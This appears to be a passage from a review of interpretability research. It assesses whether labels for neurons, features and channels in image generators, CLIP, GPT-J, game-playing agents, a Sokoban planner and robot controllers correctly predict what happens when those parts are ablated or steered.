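Each unit in these generators has an activation at every point of a coarse grid. The researchers labeled each unit with the object whose pixels had the highest IoU with the unit's active area, much as Mu and Andreas later did for scene classifiers. Here a separate network, rather than people, marked which pixels showed trees, doors and other objects. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables varied in color, material and shape.

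A unit that is active wherever trees appear might not be what produces them. Bau and colleagues therefore forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to their average value where the object is present. They defined the effect as

(tree pixels with units on − tree pixels with units off) / (tree pixels normally).

If trees cover 30 percent of the picture with the units on, 5 percent with them off and 20 percent normally, the effect is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 1.25. A computer search then looked for the 20 of the 512 units with the largest effect on each object.

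The search selected units that control trees, so their success at removing trees is partly circular. It does show that a small set of units, the same for every picture, is enough to remove them. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, where some turned into similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suspect that a generator can't easily leave out objects that define a scene, such as chairs in a conference room. They proposed this after seeing the results, but it would be easy to test by checking whether the objects that appear in most training photographs are the hardest to remove.

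The researchers tried adding doors to images of churches by forcing the same 20 door units on at one point at a time. This often produced a door when the point was on a building, especially where there were already windows or bricks, and the door's size, angle and style matched the building. It produced nothing when the point was in the sky or on a tree.

The label "door" doesn't imply that the units would fail to draw doors in places like the sky. If they simply drew doors, they should draw them anywhere. Later layers seem able to suppress their effect. When the researchers traced the intervention through the network, they found that the same change affected later layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. This shows roughly where the effect is lost, but they left open how the network suppresses it. Someone who had never looked inside the generator might still have guessed the outcome,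 because the generator learned from photographs in which doors are never in the sky. So the failure corrects the simplest reading of the label, but it isn't a successful prediction.

Another experiment in the same paper is a better test because the units were not chosen for having the largest effect. Some pictures contained ugly distortions. A person looked at the ten pictures that most activated each unit and, in about ten minutes, picked 20 units whose pictures were obviously distorted. If these units cause the distortions, switching them off should make the pictures more realistic.

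Bau and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Switching off the chosen units lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the altered picture more realistic than the original 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for random units. The researchers report that the undistorted parts of the pictures stayed the same.

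This result goes beyond what the person had already seen, because the units could have been active alongside the distortions without causing them. The random baseline was rather easy to beat, though. Random units were probably less active in the test pictures, which strongly activated the distortion units, so setting the random units to zero may have changed little. A fairer comparison would have used units that were as active as the distortion units in the same pictures.

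### Horses in a model that had only read text

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system that describes pictures. It connects an image encoder trained without text to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned pictures, converts the encoder's output into inputs for GPT-J.

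The translation from picture to words seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in this layer. The words closest to the layer's output matched the picture no better than words closest to random inputs. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers took the first noun in each caption and scored every neuron by its estimated contribution to that noun's logit (its activation times the gradient, as in the activation atlases).

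A neuron's output weights also show which words it makes more likely. For one neuron in layer 14, these words included "horses", "racing" and "ponies", and the neuron was active on the parts of pictures that showed horses. In all 12 categories tested, the areas where high-scoring neurons were active matched the object better than the areas for random neurons from the same layers.

The researchers then ablated the neurons in order of their scores. Removing up to 6,400 of them, about 1.4 percent of the neurons of this type in GPT-J, lowered the probability of the noun by 80 percent on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons barely changed the probability. Ablating the scored neurons also changed the meaning of the captions, so it could remove a concept from a description.

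This is strong evidence that the neurons matter, but it hardly tests their labels. The score is a rough estimate of how much the noun's logit would fall if the neuron were ablated, and the researchers calculated it for the same noun in the same picture. About half of the high-scoring neurons had no readable label. Measuring the probability of one noun also doesn't show whether the rest of the caption stayed intact. A more demanding test would select neurons only by their output words, ablate all the "horse" neurons while the system describes new pictures, and check whether it stops mentioning horses but still mentions the cowboy.

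### What share of features can be steered?

Besides suppressing features for written words, Joseph and colleagues measured how many of CLIP's sparse-autoencoder features strongly affect its output. They gave CLIP 5,000 words to choose from, set one feature to a high value in every patch of the picture, and recorded how each word's probability changed. A feature's steerability is roughly the sum of the squared changes. A feature scores 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if it splits the probability evenly among ten.

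The researchers counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they sampled (11 percent) passed this threshold. About 100 of the 12,000 (0.8 percent) moved all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". Another feature, "apache", spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Many others had little effect or affected hundreds of words.

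Individual neurons were steerable about as often as features. A quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50. But the autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so a feature was less likely than a neuron to add a new word.

The score behind the 11 percent measures only how concentrated a feature's effect is, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score well. Nobody compared each feature's words with a label chosen beforehand. The share of features that do what their labels predict could therefore be lower than 11 percent, if some steerable features promote the wrong words, or higher, if some features only work together or represent things that aren't on the list.

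Joseph and colleagues tested more specific predictions. CLIP can use hair color as a shortcut when it classifies celebrities as male or female, so suppressing features that are more active on blond hair should improve its accuracy on the group it does worst on. In the best layers, accuracy on that group rose from 77.78 to 81.11 percent. Suppressing random features in those layers left it at 77.78 percent. Overall accuracy also rose slightly, from 92.8 to as much as 93.6 percent.

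The intervention seems to have corrected only six photographs in the worst group, which probably contained 180, since all its reported accuracies are multiples of 1/180. The researchers also reported the best of several autoencoders for each layer. Under a looser rule that allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4 percentage points, accuracy on the worst group reached 86.67 percent.

They similarly predicted that suppressing background features would help CLIP tell land birds from water birds, which it tends to confuse when the background is misleading. The worst group's accuracy rose only from 22.43 to 24.61 percent, and in several layers it didn't change at all. With the looser rule, it rose to 36.6 percent, while suppressing random features never raised it above 22.6 percent. Accuracy again moved in the predicted direction, but most of the errors remained.

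Both predictions go a little beyond the label, because "blond hair" describes what activates a feature and the researchers predicted a change in judgments about gender. But people already suspected that CLIP relied on hair color, so the accuracy of the predictions depends on that suspicion as well as on the features. Better model accuracy alone is not evidence for any label. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, improved CLIP's accuracy on three datasets by steering unlabeled features.

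### Turning a dress red

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture that fits a text prompt. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes steering the text encoder of one such model, Stable Diffusion. This steering changes the description the generator receives. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered the image-generating network itself.

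The researchers chose features by looking only at what activates them. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different picture, and averaged the patches' representations in SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. For a request such as "red dress", they selected the feature whose average was most similar to the text. This could pick a feature for dresses instead of redness, so they also tried subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching. They added the chosen feature's direction only inside the dress and kept the prompt and the starting noise the same.

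The prediction could fail, because what activates a feature can differ from what its direction adds to a picture. The researchers tried 100 changes, such as a wooden table, in ten contexts each. Some of the original prompts asked for something else, such as a different color. The table gives average results for the best autoencoder on one generator, SANA-Sprint. The gain is how much more similar the region became to the request, according to SigLIP 2. Both columns are in thousandths.

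| Method | Gain in the chosen region | Visible change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, matched to the full request | 26.2 | 164.3 |
| One feature, matched after subtracting the object | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| Direction made from the original and desired pictures | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |

A single feature achieved 86 percent of the gain from the direction in the third row, which the researchers could make only after generating the desired picture. The figures for two other generators were 78 and 86 percent. The feature also changed the rest of the picture, but much less than rewriting the prompt did. In one example, doubling the feature's strength didn't make the dress any redder by this measure but nearly doubled the changes elsewhere.

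Xu and colleagues chose whichever strength gave the largest gain in each case, so some of the gain may be luck. If a useless feature were equally likely to raise or lower the score at each of four strengths, independently, the best of the four would show a gain 94 percent of the time. The comparison doesn't include a random feature, so we can't measure this effect directly. However, subtracting the object when choosing a feature gave larger average gains than the other method in all 45 comparisons, and both methods had the same freedom to choose the strength. Luck in that choice can't easily explain the difference. But SigLIP 2 both selected the features and scored the results, so people or an unrelated model should also judge whether the dress is red.

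The method can't select features with too few example pictures. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97 percent of the variation in the generator's activations, yet only 0.5 percent of the features sampled from it activated on enough pictures.

### Working backwards from the effect

Researchers can also use steering to find a feature's label. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) activates one feature in the image encoder of a chat model, gives the model an empty image and asks what it sees. Checking whether the resulting label predicts which real photographs activate the feature is a better test than repeating the intervention, because the photographs played no part in choosing the label.

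In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this by strengthening or weakening a feature in an image encoder and using a second network to turn the altered activations back into a picture. This sometimes revealed differences between features that respond to nearly the same photographs. For example, changing one feature made a pattern appear or disappear, while changing another made it denser.

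They then showed a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features. For each feature, the model had to predict which of two new photographs, similar overall, would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for one encoder, DINOv3.

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
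|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Photographs that activate it strongly | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus altered pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Photographs that activate it strongly and weakly | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus altered pictures | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Across four collections and two encoders, predictions from written labels alone scored 59 to 74 percent. Adding the altered pictures to the strongly activating photographs improved predictions by at most 2.8 points in seven of the eight combinations and made them worse in the other, ImageNet with DINOv3. A feature's effect on a picture is therefore some guide to which photographs will activate it. Adding ordinary photographs that barely activate the feature helped more and required no intervention.

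## Did interpretations of game-playing agents predict their failures and changes of goal?

Interpretations of two game-playing agents correctly predicted which hazards an edited agent would run into and, less reliably, where an edited agent would go. Games make these predictions fairly easy to check. For example, if a network detects buzzsaws with one feature, removing that feature should make the agent hit buzzsaws more often but avoid other hazards just as well as before.

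In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent that takes actions and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the network to make the actions that tended to lead to reward more likely.

### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it must get past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program generates the levels at random, so the agent can't just memorize them. At each step, the agent's network receives one small image of the game and has no memory of earlier ones. It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, called the value function. Since the coin is the only reward, this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

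The researchers wanted to know which objects raise or lower the estimate. The activation atlases had answered a similar question about image labels by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the output currently rises with it. This can miss things. Suppose a coin detector adds 0.1 to the estimate as its activation rises from 0 to 1, and nothing after that. At an activation of 2 the current rate is zero, so the coin seems to contribute nothing. Hilton and colleagues instead used integrated gradients, a method that raises all the activations in a layer together from zero to their actual values and averages the rate along the way:

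attribution = activation × average rate.

In the example, the average rate is 0.05, so the attribution is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which is the amount the detector added. The attributions for a layer add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with that layer set to zero.

An algorithm then grouped the attributions into a few directions, and the researchers named each direction by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. One direction detected coins, which usually raised the estimate, and others detected buzzsaws and enemies moving left, which usually lowered it.

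This helped explain some odd moments in the agent's play. Once, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues worked out both explanations after seeing the changes, though they could have tested the first by drawing similar shapes in other levels.

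Explanations based on highlighted pictures sometimes fail such tests. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined a popular idea about the game Breakout, that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks. If the idea were right, reflecting the bricks from left to right should have moved the highlighting to the other side along with the tunnel. But the highlighting's pattern and intensity changed, which counts against the idea.

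### Making the agent blind

Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the network's weights. If *h* is the list of activations at one place on the screen and *v* is the buzzsaw direction, the edited network in effect passes on

*h* − ((*h* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)) *v*

to the next layer, so nothing along *v* gets through. Each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, which is a grid of activations that all detect the same thing in different parts of the picture. The edit was therefore nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

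The researchers ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed. The table gives the percentage of levels failed for each reason.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
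| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit made failures from buzzsaws 34 times as common and didn't increase any other kind. The second made failures from left-moving enemies 29 times as common and didn't change failures from buzzsaws. An edit that made the agent worse at the game in general would have increased every kind of failure. Failures from right-moving enemies also rose eightfold after the second edit. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so the agent may have missed some of these enemies while they were still moving left. Replaying the failures would show whether the enemies had just turned around.

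This is a better test than many steering results on image models, because the researchers chose each direction by its effect on the estimate of success, not by searching for edits that cause collisions. Nobody could have worked out which channel to disconnect just from knowing the game well.

The label "buzzsaw" predicted which failures would increase, but not by how much. When buzzsaws were invisible (the last row of the table), the original agent failed 32.2 percent of levels because of them. The edit caused only about 40 percent as many of these failures. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50 percent before it began to affect the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

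### Does varied training make features easier to interpret?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features in only one of the network's five convolutional layers, the one that locates objects. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from one game level to the next, but their appearance and the rules hardly change. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are varied enough at that level.

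To test it, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents with each. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
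| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is clear, but the individual judgments were unreliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable, while the other judged 8.75 percent interpretable. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because agents trained on few levels had unusually smooth value estimates. They stopped judging once they thought the trend was obvious. The team had already noticed that it needed many levels to find any interpretable features, so the direction of the trend was hardly a new prediction. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

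Feature visualization, which works on image classifiers, produced only shapeless clouds of color for most of the CoinRun network. If a lack of visual variety was the reason, training on objects with randomly generated appearances should have helped, but it made no noticeable difference. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only when the task requires the network to deal with it, but they proposed this after the attempt failed.

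### Cheese or corner?

Attribution showed that coins raised the agent's estimate of success, but in CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues later trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents often ran past it to the end. They still played well but were pursuing something other than the coin, a problem known as goal misgeneralization. We can't predict from the attribution result alone whether an agent would choose the coin or the end of the level when the two are separated.

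The same group trained 15 networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one that was trained on mazes where the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. The mouse has to choose between them at the decision square, where the two routes separate.

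Three distances were enough to predict the outcome in 82.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. This required no look inside the network, but it did test an earlier prediction. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed before it began that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese would matter, even after accounting for the number of steps. Only the number of steps affects how soon the mouse gets its reward. But according to shard theory, which Turner favors, training gives an agent several goals, and each becomes active in situations like those in which it was rewarded. (*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) takes up this last idea using the same maze network.)

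Leaving out straight-line distance lowered accuracy slightly, from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. Among 13 of the maze networks, this distance had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

In the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), which preceded the paper, Turner and his colleagues report that they had also expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision square was close to the corner. In their first analysis, they found the opposite. They later concluded that this result was probably a statistical artifact, because the distances are strongly correlated with one another.

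### Subtracting the cheese

For their first intervention, the team calculated a "cheese vector", the network's activations with the cheese present minus its activations in the same maze without it. They measured both with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted the vector from the network's activations at every step.

Subtracting the vector has to work at the starting square. If the activations there are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the vector is (1, 1), and subtracting it from (1, 3) gives (0, 2). Elsewhere in the maze, the activations might be (4, 3) with cheese and (2, 3) without it. Subtracting the same vector gives (3, 2), which matches neither, so the mouse isn't guaranteed to ignore the cheese. Yet across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square, while adding it had no effect.

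Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese in one place. Adding it would then change little, because the network can already detect the cheese. If this is right, a cheese vector from one maze should also work in another maze with the cheese in the same place. The team tested this, and the vector worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. They already knew that vectors usually failed in other mazes, so only the success with matching positions was new. The explanation also implies that the mouse should behave exactly as if there were no cheese. In some mazes it did, but in others it took different routes.

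*Maze-solving agents* (2023) reports two forecasts that Turner wrote down before further tests. In one, having avoided looking at results from the other 14 networks, he gave an 80 percent probability that subtracting a cheese vector would obviously work on at least seven of them. It worked on all 13 that ever detour to reach cheese, although one of these rarely does so and its result was ambiguous. The remaining network had trained only with cheese in the top-right square, and the cheese never seemed to affect its behavior.

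The other forecast was about a "top-right vector", computed from the difference between a maze with a path to the extreme top-right corner and the same maze without that path. Turner gave the first version he tried only a 30 percent chance of working. It worked, and adding the vector often drew the mouse to the corner. But subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away, and vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse to the middle of larger ones. Turner writes that he doesn't know why any of this works. Two forecasts are too few to judge his calibration, but the 30 percent estimate shows that the second success surprised him.

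### Sending the mouse somewhere else

The team applied these vectors about halfway through the network, to a layer of 128 channels that each form a 16 × 16 grid, or 32,768 activations in all. They looked through the channels and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese.

If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, replacing their values with those from another maze should make the mouse act as if the cheese were where it is in that maze. Nothing should change if the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Mini and colleagues tried this on 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the locations differed and in 11 percent when they matched. The channels therefore seem to carry mostly the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

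Another measure was less favorable to the team's account. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the cheese channels were given values from randomly chosen mazes, and by 0.88 percent when the values came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese channels, but Turner thought the difference was smaller than it should have been if the account were correct.

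Next, the team raised a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went toward that square and ignored the real cheese. Turner had a hunch this would happen but, according to the blog post, he tried it before writing down a forecast.

To measure how well it worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and edited the network to target each square in turn. They then took the geometric mean of the probabilities *p* of the *n* correct steps along the shortest path,

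(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

In 13 × 13 mazes, this per-step probability averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. It is not the chance of reaching the target. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path straight to the target only 2.6 percent of the time, although it could also get there after some wrong turns.

With an edit to seven of the channels, the average fell from about 0.9 for squares on the route to the top-right corner to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps from the route and about 0.2 at 50 steps. The mouse tends to take that route without any edit, so the ratio to the unedited network is a fairer measure. It was above 1 at every distance and reached about 5 for targets near the route. Placing real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must have other ways to locate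 cheese, much as the CoinRun network had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal. A reader of the blog post asked why they don't simply represent where the cheese is. Turner replied that a signal which attracts the mouse to a place, and which follows the cheese when there is cheese, is part of what he means by a cheese-seeking motivation. The edit can't settle this, since either description implies that the mouse should go to the new location. The network that never cared about cheese might help. If it also has channels that track the cheese, raising them shouldn't attract the mouse, and this would show that a location signal isn't a goal by itself. (Agents with internal plans raise a further question, whether an edit can change a whole intended route.)

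### What outsiders expected

Before publishing these results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), a list of questions for readers to answer with probabilities. The team had already finished its first experiments, but Turner promised to publish whatever they had found. Most of the readers who answered hadn't seen the results, but one had discussed them with the team.

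Their answers provide a baseline that was missing for CLIP, where nobody had measured what people would have guessed without looking at the neurons. One question was whether some of the influences on the mouse's decisions would be stored in an obviously readable way, for example as an activation that changes where the mouse goes. Four readers put the probability at 50, 65, 90 and 90 percent. A fifth said 99 percent if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but 15 percent under a stricter reading. Channel 55 fits the description, so the readers were mostly right, and its discovery was much less surprising than it might look.

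Readers were more doubtful that the team could control the mouse precisely. Five gave probabilities of 10, 20, 20, 60 and 62 percent that, in at least 75 percent of mazes, the team could easily send the mouse to a range of squares by editing no more than 0.1 percent of the activations. The edits were small enough, since 11 activations are only about 0.03 percent of that layer. But the published measurements don't include the share of mazes in which the mouse reliably reached the chosen square, and the poor results for distant squares suggest that the doubters may have been right.

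Another reader was 75 percent confident that the team would get the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of very large mazes less than a third of the time, even by editing almost 10 percent of the activations. Turner replied that he guessed they could succeed about 50 percent of the time for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right, but he hadn't measured either. If his guesses are accurate, the reader was wrong only about the top left.

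We can't combine these answers into an overall score. Turner says that the team didn't investigate every question, and that he included some to keep readers from working out what it had found. One reader asked whether the team had written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. Turner's 80 and 30 percent don't include that expectation, so we can't use them in a calculation like the one for the striped blanket.

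## Can planning agents and robots be redirected through what was found inside them?

In the maze, a single edit could change where the mouse was heading. If an agent plans ahead, researchers should also be able to change part of its planned route and have the agent work out the rest. They have done this in the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have also used edits to slow robots down and make them carry out the wrong task, but it's less clear whether any of these edits changed a robot's goal.

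### A plan in a network that nobody taught to plan

A Sokoban player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) studied DRC, a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no planning algorithm and no model of how moves change the board. DRC is recurrent, meaning it keeps internal values from one step to the next. The version discussed here updates these values three times before each move, and researchers call each update a tick.

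The 2019 paper argued that a planning agent should make good use of extra thinking time, and DRC does. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) recounts that making DRC wait six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. This benefit was known before anyone had looked for a plan inside the network, so the later interpretations fit it after the fact and did not predict it.

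Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They trained probes to read these facts from the activations at a single square. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the network itself had worked out the future moves.

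The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and a longer path sometimes replaces one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more and more accurately over the 15 extra ticks.

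To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They left the rest of the long route unedited. An edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels, which were rotations and reflections of 25 designs.

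| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random directions | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent completed a route that had been only partly written for it, and in the published examples new arrows appeared along that route. This is good evidence that the arrows guide its behavior. But marking the short route "never" left only one good route, so the same thing could happen if "never" simply works like a wall. The success rates of the random directions also varied widely. For walking edits in the third layer, their standard deviation was 38 points, so at least one of the five directions must have worked more than half the time.

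Taufeeque and colleagues tried a similar edit on harder, ordinary levels, changing the planned direction at one square and checking whether the next move matched. Editing a box's direction worked 49.3 percent of the time on average, and in 82.5 percent of cases at least one of the three alternative directions worked. These edits seemed to fail when the push would obviously have trapped a box. Editing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1 percent of the time on average. When an edit did impose a worse plan, the network usually formed a better one as soon as the editing stopped.

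### Walking in circles

The same team noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. They proposed that it does this to gain time for planning.

If the team is right, plans should be unusually poor when a circle begins and improve faster than usual during it. The team compared steps in circles with other steps at the same point in a level. The probe's predictions scored 51 out of 100 at the start of a circle and 68 at the other steps. They then improved by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at the other steps. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start also eliminated about 75 percent of the early circles.

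The team then trained new networks that could wait instead of moving, with a smaller penalty per step. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited, while the total time they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. The forced waiting is the more convincing test, because an agent that wasted time for some other reason would probably also choose the less penalized way to waste it. However, someone who had only watched the agent play and knew that extra time helped could have made both predictions without looking inside the network.

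### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that probes aren't really needed to read the plan. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, called path channels, a high activation at a square marks a future move from that square. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right.

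The network updates these channels with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that compute each square's new value from the square and its neighbors. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start a path beside them. Others copy an activation to the next square, which extends the path forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker kernels let the path turn. Walls produce negative activations, which the copying kernels pass back along the path, erasing it. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

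When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 41.3 percent when they erased this information from only 37 of the path channels, and by 10.5 percent when they erased it from the 37 other channels. Editing path channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along the probes' directions, especially for its own movements (53.2 percent against 20.7 percent). According to the researchers, the agent's own channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box. This may explain why the walking edits by Bush and colleagues worked so well, since the agent in those levels had to walk a long way before reaching any boxes.

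This account of the kernels predicts behavior that is very hard to guess from watching the agent. If negative values at walls make the network abandon dead ends, turning them positive should make it keep a bad path. After this edit in one large level, the network planned a path straight through a wall. Across cases from 512 levels, the edit preserved the path 85.1 percent of the time in channels for distant moves, but only 48.9 percent in channels for moves in the next ten steps or so. The researchers point out that negative values have other uses in the channels for nearer moves, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

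The researchers also predicted that the network chooses the path that connects first, rather than the shorter one. The shorter path usually does connect first, because paths grow one square at a time. To test the prediction, the researchers started the network with two partly built paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer path, which is hard to explain if it favors short ones. But under the researchers' rule the two paths should have tied, and they attribute the outcome to a stronger activation on the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter path, as either rule would predict. The most informative test would leave the longer path missing two squares and the shorter one three, because the two rules would then predict different choices.

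### Failing on large levels, and a repair

DRC was trained on 10 × 10 levels, and its final part accepts only that size. In 2024, the team replaced that part with probes that read the next move, which let the rest of the network play on larger boards. It solved 64 of 484 levels with both sides longer than ten squares. But it failed on simple zig-zag corridors once the board reached 16 × 16, no matter how much time it had to compute.

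The team found this failure by testing the network and explained it only later. Activations fade as a path gets longer. If each copy kept 90 percent of the previous value, 35 percent would be left after 10 squares and 12 percent after 20. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would turn 0.9 into 1.08, and the signal would no longer fade.

The explanation didn't predict the failure, but it did suggest a repair. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the network's internal values by 1.2, the network could solve zig-zags up to 25 × 25, and a 40 × 40 version of another level that it had previously solved only at 20 × 20. (The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix shows the network getting stuck in a loop at that setting.) Scaling only the kernels of the path channels, the change their explanation most directly suggests, worked less well.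 The researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the whole plan.

### Making a robot slower or lower

In Sokoban, the edited agent still put the boxes on the targets, so the edits changed its route but not its goal. With robots, researchers have mostly changed the style of a movement, which is even less fundamental than the route.

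A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Many of these models output movements as rarely used tokens from their text vocabulary.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that still represent words after this training. As with the "horses" neuron in GPT-J, a neuron's output weights show which tokens it makes more likely. For one neuron, these tokens included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". The researchers chose groups of neurons by their words and set the neurons' activations to a fixed value while the robot worked.

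Häon and colleagues used neurons labeled "fast" and "slow" to steer a model called OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks. This was a real test of the labels, because nobody had told the model which movement tokens are slow. The robot's arm moved 27.73 percent farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, but the size of the effect varied greatly between settings and was close to zero in one. The average compares the two groups with each other, so it doesn't show how much either changed the robot's normal movement.

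They then trained another model, π0-FAST, to control a real arm. In one task, the arm lifted a toy penguin into a basket, and the training examples included equal numbers of low, medium and high lifts, all with the same instruction. Over ten attempts per condition, steering six "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts. Steering six random neurons changed little, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering the "low" neurons. Steering "high" neurons left the lifts about the same as without steering.

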